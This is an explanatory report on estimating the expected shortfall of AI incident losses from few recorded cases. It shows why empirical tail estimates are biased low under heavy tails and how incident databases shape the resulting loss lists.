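# Estimating the severity of rare AI incidents from few recorded cases, and why simple tail-loss estimates come out too low

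## What is being estimated, and from what

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. The measure comes from finance, where banks use it to work out how much capital they need against bad outcomes, but it can be calculated for any list of losses. For AI incidents, the task is to estimate the average loss in the worst incidents of one kind from a short list of recorded incidents and their losses. The list might cover customer-service chatbots giving out false information, or coding tools deleting a company's data. If it has twenty incidents, the worst 10% consists of two.

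### Who needs the figure

Insurers need severity estimates to set prices and to decide how much money to keep in reserve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to insure AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight. In their proposal, the price of a policy starts from an expected loss, calculated as severity × probability × usage. An average severity is enough for that calculation, but not for deciding how much capital to hold. Suppose every data leak at one company costs $25,000, while at another 99 leaks in 100 cost $10,000 and the remaining one costs $1.51 million. The average leak costs $25,000 at both. An insurer with $100,000 set aside can pay for any single leak at the first company, but not for the $1.51 million leak at the second. According to Trout and colleagues, losses with the same expected value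 but a higher variance require much larger capital buffers.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including that its probability and severity can be assessed and that its maximum loss is bounded. AI currently meets these conditions poorly. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers lack the data on loss frequency and severity that all pricing requires, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. The AI insurance model in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes its severities from scenarios because no systematic claim histories for AI agents exist yet.

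Regulators and AI developers can use the figure too. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can comply with their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's chapter on large-scale risks, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers who sign the Code to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each such risk. It suggests historical incident data as one input. It accepts formats such as a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros, or a verbal score such as "moderate", so a number is not required. The developer reports on its assessment to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. If the report does give a number, its readers need to know whether that number describes a typical incident or a very bad one.

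### Severity, frequency and the two tail measures

Severity is the size of the loss in one incident, in a stated unit such as dollars or deaths. Frequency is the number of incidents per unit of time or use. Either can change without the other. A company that runs its chatbot ten times as often can expect roughly ten times as many false answers, while the loss from each one may stay the same.

Some harms have no natural unit. *Name it to tame it*, which sets out the OECD's definitions of AI incidents, gives financial loss and the number of people affected as examples of quantifiable harm, and describes reputational and psychological harm as harder to quantify. An estimate in dollars therefore covers only the harm that someone has assigned a monetary value.

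Measuring the tail of a distribution starts with a choice of tail probability p, the share of worst cases to consider. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that an incident exceeds with probability p. Expected shortfall (ES), also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss within the worst share p. Bartl and Eckstein (2026), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, define it formally as an average of VaRs. If VaR(s) is the loss that an incident exceeds with probability s, then

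ES(p) = (1/p) × ∫ VaR(s) ds, with s running from 0 to p.

Expected shortfall (ES) has replaced value-at-risk (VaR) as the official measure for setting banks' minimum capital requirements (Li, Zhang and He, 2026, *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization*).

Both are easy to work out by hand. Here are twenty invented losses from incidents of one kind, in thousands of dollars, smallest first:

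10, 11, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16, 18, 19, 21, 24, 27, 32, 40, 60, 120

The twenty losses total $500,000, so the average incident costs $25,000. At p = 10%, the VaR is $40,000, because exactly two losses exceed that amount, and the ES is the average of those two losses, $60,000 and $120,000, which is $90,000. At p = 20%, the VaR is $27,000 and the ES is ($32,000 + $40,000 + $60,000 + $120,000)/4, or $63,000. At p = 5%, the VaR is $60,000 and the ES is the largest loss, $120,000. When p does not correspond to a whole number of incidents, the loss at the boundary counts in part. For example, the worst 12.5% of twenty incidents is 2.5 incidents, so the ES is ($120,000 + $60,000 + half of $40,000)/2.5, or $80,000.

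Formulas that give the same estimate on long records can give different estimates on a list this short. Li and colleagues divide the sum of all losses at or above the estimated VaR by the number of incidents in the worst share. With a VaR of $40,000 at p = 10%, that gives ($40,000 + $60,000 + $120,000)/2 = $110,000, because the $40,000 loss is included in the sum but not in the count. The rest of this report uses Bartl and Eckstein's formula, which gives $90,000.

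The largest loss affects ES far more than it affects VaR. If the worst incident had cost $1.2 million instead of $120,000, the VaR at 10% would still be $40,000, but the ES would rise from $90,000 to $630,000. If that incident had not been recorded, the VaR of the remaining nineteen would still be $40,000, but the ES would fall to about $50,500. ES is the better measure of how bad the worst cases are, because VaR only marks the point where they begin. However, Bartl and Eckstein warn that changing a single data point can significantly distort the ES estimate.

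### Empirical and fitted estimates

The true ES depends on the true distribution of losses, which nobody knows. A plug-in estimator puts an estimated distribution into the formula instead.

The empirical plug-in estimator uses the raw sample as that distribution. Each of the n recorded losses gets probability 1/n, and every other loss gets probability zero. The hand calculation did this with the twenty invented incidents, which meant assuming that no incident of this kind costs more than $120,000. When losses are heavy-tailed, such an assumption usually makes the estimate too low.

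For the fitted plug-in estimator, the analyst picks a family of distributions, finds the member that best matches the recorded losses, and puts that curve into the formula. The curve can extend past the largest recorded loss and so give some probability to incidents worse than any on the list. How much probability depends on the family, and the data may provide little evidence about which family is right. Analysts accept the risk of choosing the wrong family because assuming no family can be worse. Bartl and Eckstein, whose own method assumes no particular curve, give the example of 250 observations and a tail probability of 1%, which leaves about three data points in the tail. They write that in such cases some assumption about the shape of the distribution is often necessary for reasonable accuracy.

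### Heavy tails and the Pareto law

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate the average or the total. The usual model is the Pareto law. In its simplest form, the probability that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a), for x of at least 1.

The unit here is the smallest possible loss, which could be $10,000 for the invented list. The number a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 1.5, about 3.2% of losses exceed 10 units and 0.1% exceed 100 units. Under a light-tailed exponential distribution with the same average, the chance of a loss above 100 units is about one in 300 trillion.

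Real losses may follow such a law only when x is large, in which case the tail index a describes only that part of the distribution. Statisticians often use the shape parameter ξ = 1/a instead, so that a larger number means a heavier tail. ξ sets the heaviness of the tail in the generalized Pareto distribution, which they fit to the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold.

The average of a Pareto loss is the area under the curve P(X > x). Between 0 and 1 the probability is 1, which contributes an area of 1. From 1 onwards the area under x^(−a) is 1/(a − 1), provided a is above 1. The sum of the two is

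mean = a/(a − 1).

The VaR is the x at which x^(−a) equals p, which is p^(−1/a). To get the ES, consider only the losses above the VaR. The probability that one of them exceeds c times the VaR is c^(−a), which is the original law again with the VaR as its unit. Their average must therefore be the VaR times a/(a − 1):

ES(p) = p^(−1/a) × a/(a − 1).

For a law whose smallest loss is some other amount, that amount multiplies the whole expression, as in the version that Bartl and Eckstein give. At a tail probability of 5%, the formulas produce these values, in units of the smallest loss:

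| Tail index a | Shape ξ | Mean | VaR (5%) | ES (5%) | Worst 5% as a share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 7.4 | 22 | 37% |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 | 73 | 61% |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 | 15 | 168 | 76% |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 | 19 | 1,961 | 97% |

As a falls toward 1, the VaR approaches 20, but the factor a/(a − 1) grows without limit, and so do the mean and the ES. Small errors in a therefore have a larger effect on the ES as a nears 1. Lowering a from 3 to 2.9 raises the ES by about 5%, while lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 more than doubles it. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and so is the ES at every tail probability. Any actual list of losses still has a finite average, but that average doesn't settle on a fixed value and tends to climb as the list gets longer.

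Trout and colleagues worry that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if nobody tries to control the worst cases. They argue that if the tails are heavy enough, selling more policies no longer makes an insurer safer, because its exposure to catastrophe grows faster than its premiums.

### The same twenty losses with a fitted curve

The formulas let us compare fitted estimates with the empirical one. With $10,000 as the unit, the invented losses run from 1 to 12. The value of a that makes the recorded losses most probable is the number of losses divided by the sum of their natural logarithms, which is 20/13.1, or about 1.52. Losses are also commonly modeled with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Fitting it to the same list in the same way gives a third set of figures.

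| Distribution put into the formula | VaR (10%) | ES (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sample (empirical) | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Fitted Pareto | $45,000 | $132,000 |
| Fitted lognormal | $43,000 | $60,000 |

The three estimates nearly agree on where the worst tenth of incidents begins, but their averages for that tenth differ by more than a factor of two. The list has only two incidents in that range, too few to settle which average is right. Fitting a curve doesn't always raise the estimate, since the lognormal average is lower than the empirical one. The lognormal also allows losses under $10,000, which the list doesn't contain, but this mismatch in small incidents is not a reason to reject it for estimating large ones.

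### Incident records and bank returns

Under the OECD definition, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. A record of an incident exists only if someone wrote it down, and it may not state a loss. A bank's daily return series, by contrast, has a figure in money for every trading day, including the uneventful ones.

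For a bank, the worst 1% means the worst 1% of days, or two to three days in a year of 250 trading days, whereas for AI incidents, the worst 10% means the worst tenth of incidents. To estimate what to expect in a year, we also need to know how often incidents happen. If incidents like the invented ones happen eight times a year, one from the worst tenth occurs about every 15 months. Its average cost is $90,000 on the empirical estimate and $132,000 on the Pareto estimate.

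## Why the average of the worst recorded losses is usually too low

If many companies each kept a list of twenty incidents of the same kind, with losses from the same true distribution, their empirical ES estimates would differ because their lists would differ. The estimator's mean bias is the average of these estimates minus the true ES, and its median bias is their median minus the true ES. Both are negative for the heavy-tailed distributions considered here, but they can differ greatly in size. A short proof shows that the mean bias is negative for light tails as well. The median bias depends on how heavy the tail is, and it matters more to a company that has only one list.

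### Expected shortfall as a minimum

The proof uses a second formula for ES, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2002 and which Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, take as their starting point:

ES(p) = the minimum over c of c + E[max(X − c, 0)]/p.

Here X is the loss, c is a trial threshold, and E[...] is the average over the true distribution. The term max(X − c, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't.

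Raising c by one dollar increases the first term by a dollar and reduces the second by P(X > c)/p dollars. While more than a share p of losses exceed c, the second change is larger, so raising c lowers the total. The total stops falling when exactly a share p of losses exceed c, which makes c the VaR. The second term is then the average excess over the VaR among the worst share p of losses. Adding the VaR gives the average size of those losses, which is the ES.

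The twenty invented losses from the previous section confirm this. At p = 10%, dividing by 20 and then by 0.10 is the same as dividing by 2. With c at $40,000, two losses exceed it, by $20,000 and $80,000, which gives $40,000 + $100,000/2 = $90,000, the same ES as before. Every threshold from $40,000 to $60,000 gives the same result, while a threshold of $30,000 gives $96,000 and one of $80,000 gives $100,000.

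### The proof

Call the true VaR c*. Now replace the true average in the formula with the average over n recorded losses:

c + (1/n) × [max(X₁ − c, 0) + ... + max(Xₙ − c, 0)]/p.

The minimum of this expression over c is the empirical ES. The argument then takes three steps.

1. Fix c at c*. A sample average is right on average, so over many samples the expression averages exactly c* + E[max(X − c*, 0)]/p, which is the true ES.
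2. In any one sample, the empirical estimator uses whichever c makes the expression smallest. Its value is therefore never higher than the value at c*.
3. Since the estimate is never higher than a quantity that averages the true ES, its own average cannot be higher than the true ES.

The expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values. The gap comes from using the same data to choose the threshold and to compute the average.

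With twenty losses and p = 5%, the estimate is the largest loss. In 38% of such lists, exactly one loss exceeds the true VaR. The expression at c* then also equals the largest loss, so choosing c from the data makes no difference. In another 36%, no loss exceeds the true VaR. The expression at c* then equals the VaR, and the estimate is lower because the largest recorded loss is below the VaR. In the remaining 26%, two or more losses exceed the true VaR. The estimate is again lower, because the expression at c* adds up the excess of each of these losses, while the estimate includes only the largest.

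The standard conditions are that the losses are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean. If the mean is infinite, every estimate from actual losses is infinitely too low. The three steps require only that each loss follows the true distribution, so the bias remains even if incidents are dependent. The figures below assume independent losses.

The same bias affects any calculation that minimizes an average over a sample. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) explains that the sample version gives a more optimistic answer than the true problem because it requires hedging only against what did happen, rather than everything that could happen.

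### Twenty losses from a known law

The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which we can calculate only when the true ES is known. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and a smallest loss of $10,000. From the formula in the previous section, the true ES at p = 5% is 22.1 times the smallest loss, or $221,000.

A company has a list of twenty such losses, and its estimate is the largest of them, M. All twenty losses must be at or below x for M to be at or below x, so, with $10,000 as the unit,

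P(M ≤ x) = (1 − x^(−1.5))^20.

Integrating this gives the average of M as Γ(21) × Γ(1/3)/Γ(20⅓), or about 19.85, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average estimate is therefore about $198,500, which is 10% too low.

Setting the probability to one half gives a median estimate of 9.5 units, or $95,000, which is less than half the true ES of 22.1 units. Putting 22.1 into the formula gives 0.82, so 82% of lists produce an estimate below the true ES.

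These figures are so far apart because a few enormous losses raise the true ES to $221,000, an amount that only about one incident in 104 exceeds. A list of twenty incidents has an 18% chance of containing one that large. The estimate must be too low unless the list contains one, and then it is usually far too high. Estimates above the true ES average about $694,000, and those below it average about $93,000. Together they give the overall average of $198,500, though few companies would get an estimate close to that.

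The largest loss on the invented list from the previous section, $120,000, is higher than the largest loss on 61% of lists drawn from this law. It is still $101,000 below the true ES.

### Mean bias and median bias move apart

Repeating the calculation for other tail indices shows how the two biases change as the tail gets heavier. All amounts are in units of the smallest loss and assume twenty losses and p = 5%.

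| Tail index a | True ES | Average estimate | Median estimate | Mean bias | Median bias | Estimates below the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 | −9% | −24% | 74% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 5.4 | −11% | −39% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 9.5 | −10% | −57% | 82% |
| 1.2 | 73 | 68 | 17 | −7% | −77% | 89% |
| 1.1 | 168 | 160 | 22 | −4% | −87% | 93% |

As a falls from 2 to 1.1 and the tail gets heavier, the typical shortfall rises from 39% to 87%, while the mean bias shrinks from 11% to 4% of the true value. Judging the estimator by its mean bias alone would therefore wrongly suggest that it improves with heavier tails.

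At a = 1.1, only 7% of lists give an estimate above the true ES, but those estimates average about 1,900 units, more than eleven times the true value. They raise the average across all lists to 160, although estimates from the other 93% average just 31.

A small mean bias might be some comfort to an insurer with separate estimates for hundreds of unrelated risks, since a few huge overestimates could offset many underestimates in its total. A company with one list of AI incidents has no other estimates to offset its error. Its estimate is more likely to be near the median of the estimates that all the possible lists would give than near their mean.

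### The part of the distribution beyond the largest loss

The empirical estimator leaves out losses larger than any on record, a part of the distribution that Taleb calls the invisible tail in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). The chance that the next loss falls there is small and doesn't depend on how heavy the tail is. After twenty independent losses from the same continuous distribution, that chance is one in 21.

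The share of the true mean in that missing part does depend on the tail. For a Pareto law with exponent a, losses above K (in units of the smallest loss) make up a share K^(1 − a) of the true mean. Averaged over many lists of twenty losses, losses larger than any on the list make up 12% of the true mean for a = 3, 33% for a = 1.5 and 73% for a = 1.1.

Taleb thinks the empirical distribution misleads people about tail losses because it estimates their frequency well. As a sample grows, the observed frequency of losses above any fixed amount approaches the true frequency at the same rate for heavy and light tails, and the error gets smaller toward the extremes. But a severity estimate multiplies each frequency by the size of the loss, so a tiny error in the frequency of a very large loss can be a large error in money. For US stock indices, he reports that the empirical distribution understates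 tail payoffs by a factor of 5 to 70. That range describes the deep tail and is not a correction factor for an ES at 5%.

He compares the mistake to the belief, described by the Roman poet Lucretius, that the tallest mountain one has seen must be the tallest there is. His other example is the high-water mark of the 1910 flood in Paris. A later flood will eventually exceed it, so a planner needs to decide how much higher to build.

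### When rounding reverses the mean bias

The proof covers the exact formula for ES, which gives partial weight to a loss at the boundary of the tail. A rule that rounds the number of losses in the tail can give a different result.

For thirty losses from the same law with a = 1.5, again at p = 5%, the worst share contains 1.5 losses. The exact formula adds the largest loss to half of the second largest and divides by 1.5. Its average over many lists is about $202,000, below the true $221,000, which is consistent with the proof. Rounding 1.5 down to one uses only the largest loss, which averages about $260,000, or 18% too high. In effect, this rule estimates the ES for the worst thirtieth of incidents. The true value of that ES is about $290,000, so the rule underestimates it while overestimating the ES at 5%. Rounding up to two losses gives an average estimate of about $173,000.

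The formula that Li and colleagues use can also overstate the tail loss. For lists of twenty losses at p = 5%, it adds the second-largest loss to the largest, and its estimates average about $265,000.

Even when the mean bias is positive, a company with only one list may still get an estimate that is too low. For thirty losses and the rule that rounds down, the median estimate is about $124,000, and 75% of lists give an estimate below the true value. Anyone comparing published estimates from short records needs to know which rule produced them, because the choice of rule can change the average by more than the mean bias.

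### How the bias changes with a longer record

An argument much like the proof shows that the average estimate cannot fall when the record gets longer. Removing each loss in turn from a list of n + 1 losses gives n + 1 shorter lists. At every threshold c, the expression for the full list is the average of the expressions for the shorter lists. The estimate for the full list uses a single c, while the estimate for each shorter list can use whichever c gives that list the lowest value. The full list's estimate is therefore at least as high as the average of the shorter lists' estimates.

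For the Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, the true expected shortfall is $221,000. The average estimate rises from $198,500 with twenty losses to about $209,000 with forty and $216,000 with a hundred.

García-Risueño (2025), in *Historical Simulation Systematically Underestimates the Expected Shortfall*, found the same pattern with distributions fitted to market data. He fitted four kinds of distribution to the daily returns of two bonds (BASF and Charles Schwab) and two stocks (Apple and Shell), and kept the best fit for each. He then generated half a million synthetic datasets of each sample size from each chosen distribution and calculated the ES of each dataset at p = 2.5%. He used the European Banking Authority's formula, which avoids the rounding problem by giving the boundary observation partial weight.

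For all four products, the average ES rose steadily with the sample size until it reached a plateau. For the BASF bond, it was still far below the plateau with fewer than 100 returns. The ordinary average of the same synthetic returns showed no such trend, because it doesn't depend on a threshold chosen from the data.

His simulations also show that the bias occurs even when losses are limited. He discarded any synthetic bond return beyond 30 points in either direction, for bonds usually priced around 100, and the ES still came out too low in small samples. A policy limit that caps the cost of each AI incident would likewise leave some bias, because a short list of incidents can still miss most of the large losses below the cap.

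A bank can lengthen its record by adding older returns, though García-Risueño warns that these may no longer describe the current market. Old AI incidents may likewise no longer describe current systems, and a new kind of system may have no earlier years to add.

### Large errors remain possible with thousands of losses

A longer record reduces the mean bias, but large errors in individual estimates become rare only slowly. Bartl and Eckstein show that when losses are heavy-tailed, the chance that the empirical ES is off by more than a given amount falls more slowly than exponentially with the number of losses, n. For a Pareto law with a tail index a above 2, they prove that this chance is at least a constant divided by n^(a − 1). At a = 2.2, ten times as many losses can therefore cut it by a factor of no more than about 16 in the long run. Statisticians often judge an estimator by the central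 limit theorem's bell-curve approximation, which is too optimistic here because it implies an exponential fall.

Their simulation used this tail index with p = 10%, where the true ES is about 5.2 units. They drew a million samples of 3,250 losses each. The empirical estimate was off by more than one unit in 13,637 samples, or 1.4%. At least one estimate was off by more than ten times the true value. An error that large must be an overestimate, because an estimate can't be too low by more than the true value.

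They also find that ES estimates from small blocks of data are skewed to the right, so the median of the block estimates is often too low. The table above shows the same gap between median and mean. Bartl and Eckstein show that even when losses have a fixed upper limit, and therefore no heavy tail, the average size of the error can include a term that the central limit theorem leaves out. This term depends on how steeply the VaR changes near the chosen p, and it matters most in short records.

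Their result for the Pareto law assumes a finite variance, which requires a to be above 2. At a = 1.5, as in the main example, the variance is infinite and the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply. An analyst therefore has no basis for putting a standard margin of error around an ES estimate from such losses.

### The share of total cost from the largest losses

Another common measure of severity is the share of the total cost that came from the worst few incidents. This share has a stronger downward bias than the ES when the tail is very heavy. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, studied it mainly for wealth, such as the share owned by the richest 1%. They proved that, for a fixed threshold, the average of the sample share is below the true share at every sample size.

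The simulation used a Pareto law with a = 1.1, for which the largest 1% of values make up 66% of the total. The estimates were as follows.

| Number of values in the sample | Average estimated share | Median estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 46% |
| 1 million | 58% | 56% |
| 100 million | 61% | 59% |

For the same tail index, the mean bias of the ES was only 4% with twenty losses, because a few enormous overestimates offset the many low estimates. Overestimates of the share are too small to do this. A huge loss adds to both the cost of the worst incidents and the total cost, so each extra dollar in the largest loss raises the share by less than the dollar before it, and the share can never exceed 100%. The mean and median estimates of the share are therefore both well below the true value.

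Taleb and Douady conjecture that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(a − 1)). At a = 1.1, halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. In their simulations, the bias shrinks somewhat faster, falling by about two thirds between a thousand and a million values, but no record of AI incidents could grow fast enough for this to help much.

If the worst 1% of incidents account for a growing share of recorded costs, the reason may be that the database has grown. Taleb and Douady describe such trends as an illusion of structural change. They also prove that calculating the share separately for each group in a sample and taking a weighted average gives a lower result, on average, than calculating it from the whole sample. An analyst who averages the shares for individual AI developers or years therefore adds to the downward bias.

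### Risk bias: when the estimate becomes a reserve

An insurer may set aside its estimate of the expected shortfall (ES) as a reserve against the next loss. Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, argue that the right test is then whether the reserve is enough once we account for the uncertainty in the estimate.

The insurer holds the estimated ES, R, in reserve against the next loss, X. The reserve leaves X − R uncovered, where a negative value means money left over. R is uncertain as well as X, because it depends on which losses happened to be on the list. The risk bias is the ES of X − R, calculated over every combination of list and next loss. A risk bias of zero means the reserve is exactly sufficient by this standard, and a positive one is the extra amount the insurer would have to hold.

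An estimator with no mean bias can still have a positive risk bias. For a reserve of known size r, the ES of X − r is the true ES minus r. Averaged over all possible lists, this is the true ES minus the average reserve, which is zero when the estimator is right on average. But the risk bias pools all the lists before taking the worst share, so a single threshold c has to serve every list. Taking the minimum after averaging cannot give a lower value than averaging the separate minimums. Hence

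risk bias ≥ true ES − average reserve.

The inequality is strict unless one threshold is the best choice for practically every list. The practical reason is that the worst outcomes occur mostly when the reserve was too low, and the extra money one insurer holds after an unusually bad list does not help another whose list was unusually mild.

In the main example, the reserve is the largest of twenty losses from the Pareto law with a = 1.5. If the reserve is M units, the next loss exceeds it by 2/√M units on average, counting zero when it doesn't exceed it. This excess averages 0.651 units over all lists. Dividing by p = 0.05 gives 13.0 units, the value of the expression in the minimum formula at c = 0. The best threshold is slightly below zero and lowers this value by less than 0.01, so the risk bias is about $130,000.

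Only $22,500 of the $130,000 correction is the mean bias. If the insurer knew the mean bias and added $22,500 to every estimate, the reserve would be right on average, but the insurer would still need another $107,500 because it has to learn about the tail from twenty incidents. The full correction would bring the average reserve to about $329,000, compared with $221,000 for an insurer that knew the true distribution.

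Pitera and Schmidt (2020), in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, report a similar case in which a fitted estimator averaged 6.73, almost matching the true ES of 6.70, but still left too little in reserve. High and low reserves don't cancel out under ES as they would if risk were measured by the plain average loss, in which case mean bias and risk bias would differ only in sign.

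Besbes and Rieger show that the problem extends to any decision that depends on a sample. In one example, a decision-maker can either pay a fixed 1 or bear a future cost that is 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. At p = 50%, both options have an ES of 1, so neither choice is a mistake. But if the decision-maker pays the fixed 1 only when a single past observation of the cost was 2, the final loss is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 9/16, 4/16 and 3/16, and the ES rises to 1.25. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from letting a random sample determine the choice. In their numerical examples, which include ordering stock under uncertain demand, this effect accounted for 74% to 97% of the tail risk added by not knowing the true distribution.

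## Turning incident reports into a list of losses

In the twenty invented losses, every incident had an amount and was clearly separate from the others. Real reports of AI incidents often lack both. Most are news stories, and an analyst has to decide which stories to use, which ones describe the same event and what each event cost. These decisions can nearly halve the ES before anyone chooses an estimator.

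### Three public databases

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit reports, mostly news articles, which human editors group into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID held 1,460 incidents in about May 2026. By then it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, although some also search for incidents. The AIID's definition of an incident includes near harms, so some entries involve no loss.

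The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on software instead of contributors. At about the same date, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and large language models (LLMs) sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. The system processes the news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event that appear further apart can be recorded as separate incidents. It also lets in what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are stories about a pattern of events.

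The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses an LLM to classify each one and rate the severity of the harm. In November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reported 1,600 classified incidents. Because the tracker and the AIID share their incidents, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The AIID and AIM probably also draw on many of the same news stories.

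Some kinds of incident have better records elsewhere. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021 such reports for 2025. For the same year, they cite FBI figures of about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The average is about $144,000 per complaint, but calculating how bad the worst 5% were would require the individual losses.

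### Which kind of incident

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which contains 1,498 incidents. The tracker assigns 567 of them to malicious actors, 314 to failures and limitations of AI systems, and 243 to discrimination and toxic content. Most incidents in the malicious-actor group are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. An estimate from the whole export would combine scam victims' losses with losses from software faults, so it would change whenever the proportions of incident types changed.

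Mengesha and colleagues define a kind of incident by its subject at risk, opportunity for harm, risk event and timeframe. One of their questions is how many people lost money in a calendar year, among US residents who saw online investment scams with AI-generated video, images or voices. For a severity list, the analyst uses the same definition to select incidents and then determines the loss from each one.

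A precise definition can leave very few cases. The researchers' LLM found twelve AIID entries for 2025 about conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Six described individual people, three reported safety tests and three were composite narratives. In AIM, it found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed composites and duplicates. Without this filtering, the list would have been much longer, and most entries would not have been distinct individual cases.

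The researchers compared the LLM's selection with human raters' selections on two questions, using a score where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On average, the LLM agreed with people more (0.69 and 0.81 on the two questions) than people agreed with each other (0.56 and 0.68). This check is rough because each question had only three or four raters.

### What counts as one incident

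AIID editors face this problem regularly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. In another case, a single entry covers an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The editors have proposed the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database.

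Suppose the $120,000 loss on the invented list came from one faulty update to a coding tool, which deleted data at four companies and cost each of them $30,000. An editor who counts faults would leave the list as it is, but one who counts affected companies would replace that loss with four losses of $30,000. The list would then have 23 losses, the largest would be $60,000, and the worst 10% would consist of 2.3 losses. The ES would fall from $90,000 to ($60,000 + $40,000 + 0.3 × $32,000)/2.3, or about $47,700.

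The total loss is $500,000 either way, and the expected cost per year is also the same, because the second editor lists more incidents with a lower average loss. Splitting the fault into several incidents changes only the estimate of how bad a single incident can be.

Which list to use depends on whom the insurer covers. An insurer covering the tool's developer may have to compensate all four companies, so it needs the loss per fault. An insurer covering only one of the companies needs the loss per company. An insurer covering all four also needs the loss per fault, because one update can trigger four claims at once.

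Automated collection can also duplicate a loss. If news coverage of the update lasts for weeks, AIM might record the update as two entries, each with the full $120,000 loss. The list then has 21 losses, two of them for the same event, and the ES rises to about $117,000. An analyst should therefore decide what counts as one incident before looking at the amounts, and then check the largest losses for duplicates by hand.

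### Which harm, and whose

One incident can cost a company money, expose its customers' data and injure someone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* originally rated ten types of harm and now rates thirteen. The June 2026 export has thirty ratings per incident because each of the original ten types has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the LLM inferred from the description.

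Tangible harm is easier to list than intangible harm. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, explains that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy because the harm is observable. Financial loss and deaths both qualify, but they need separate lists unless the analyst puts a price on a death. A list of financial losses should also state whose losses it covers and whether it includes indirect costs, such as customers who leave after an outage.

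Sorting incidents by their highest rating in any category, as the tracker's charts can do, does not avoid this choice. Mylius (2025), who built the classification tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that a given level means the same amount of harm across categories, so a 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm can't be treated as equal losses.

### Severity ratings are not amounts

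The tracker rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), though the June 2026 export also contains some zeros. Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm and ten are rated 5. The lowest level includes incidents with no reported financial harm, so the 1,166 are not all small losses. Which incidents make up "the worst 5%" therefore depends on whether those rated 1 or below are included. The ten incidents rated 5 are 0.7% of the export, but at least 3% of the incidents with a financial rating above 1.

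The research group MIT FutureTech used a related scale with wide levels to ask experts how likely different levels of AI harm were by 2030.

| Level | Financial loss |
|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or less than $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

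The scale builds on work by CSET and Mylius, as the tracker's does, but converting the tracker's ratings into dollars this way would be risky. The ten incidents rated 5 would each have cost at least $100 billion, or at least $1 trillion together, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker's levels have different cutoffs or some of its ratings are wrong.

On the FutureTech scale, all twenty invented losses are at level 2, so the average rating is 2, both overall and for the worst 10%. If the largest loss had been $900,000 instead of $120,000, the ES would have been $480,000 instead of $90,000, but every rating would still be 2. Higher levels cover wider dollar ranges. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites an AI-assisted scam that cost $25.6 million, which would be at level 3 along with losses of $1 million and $99 million.

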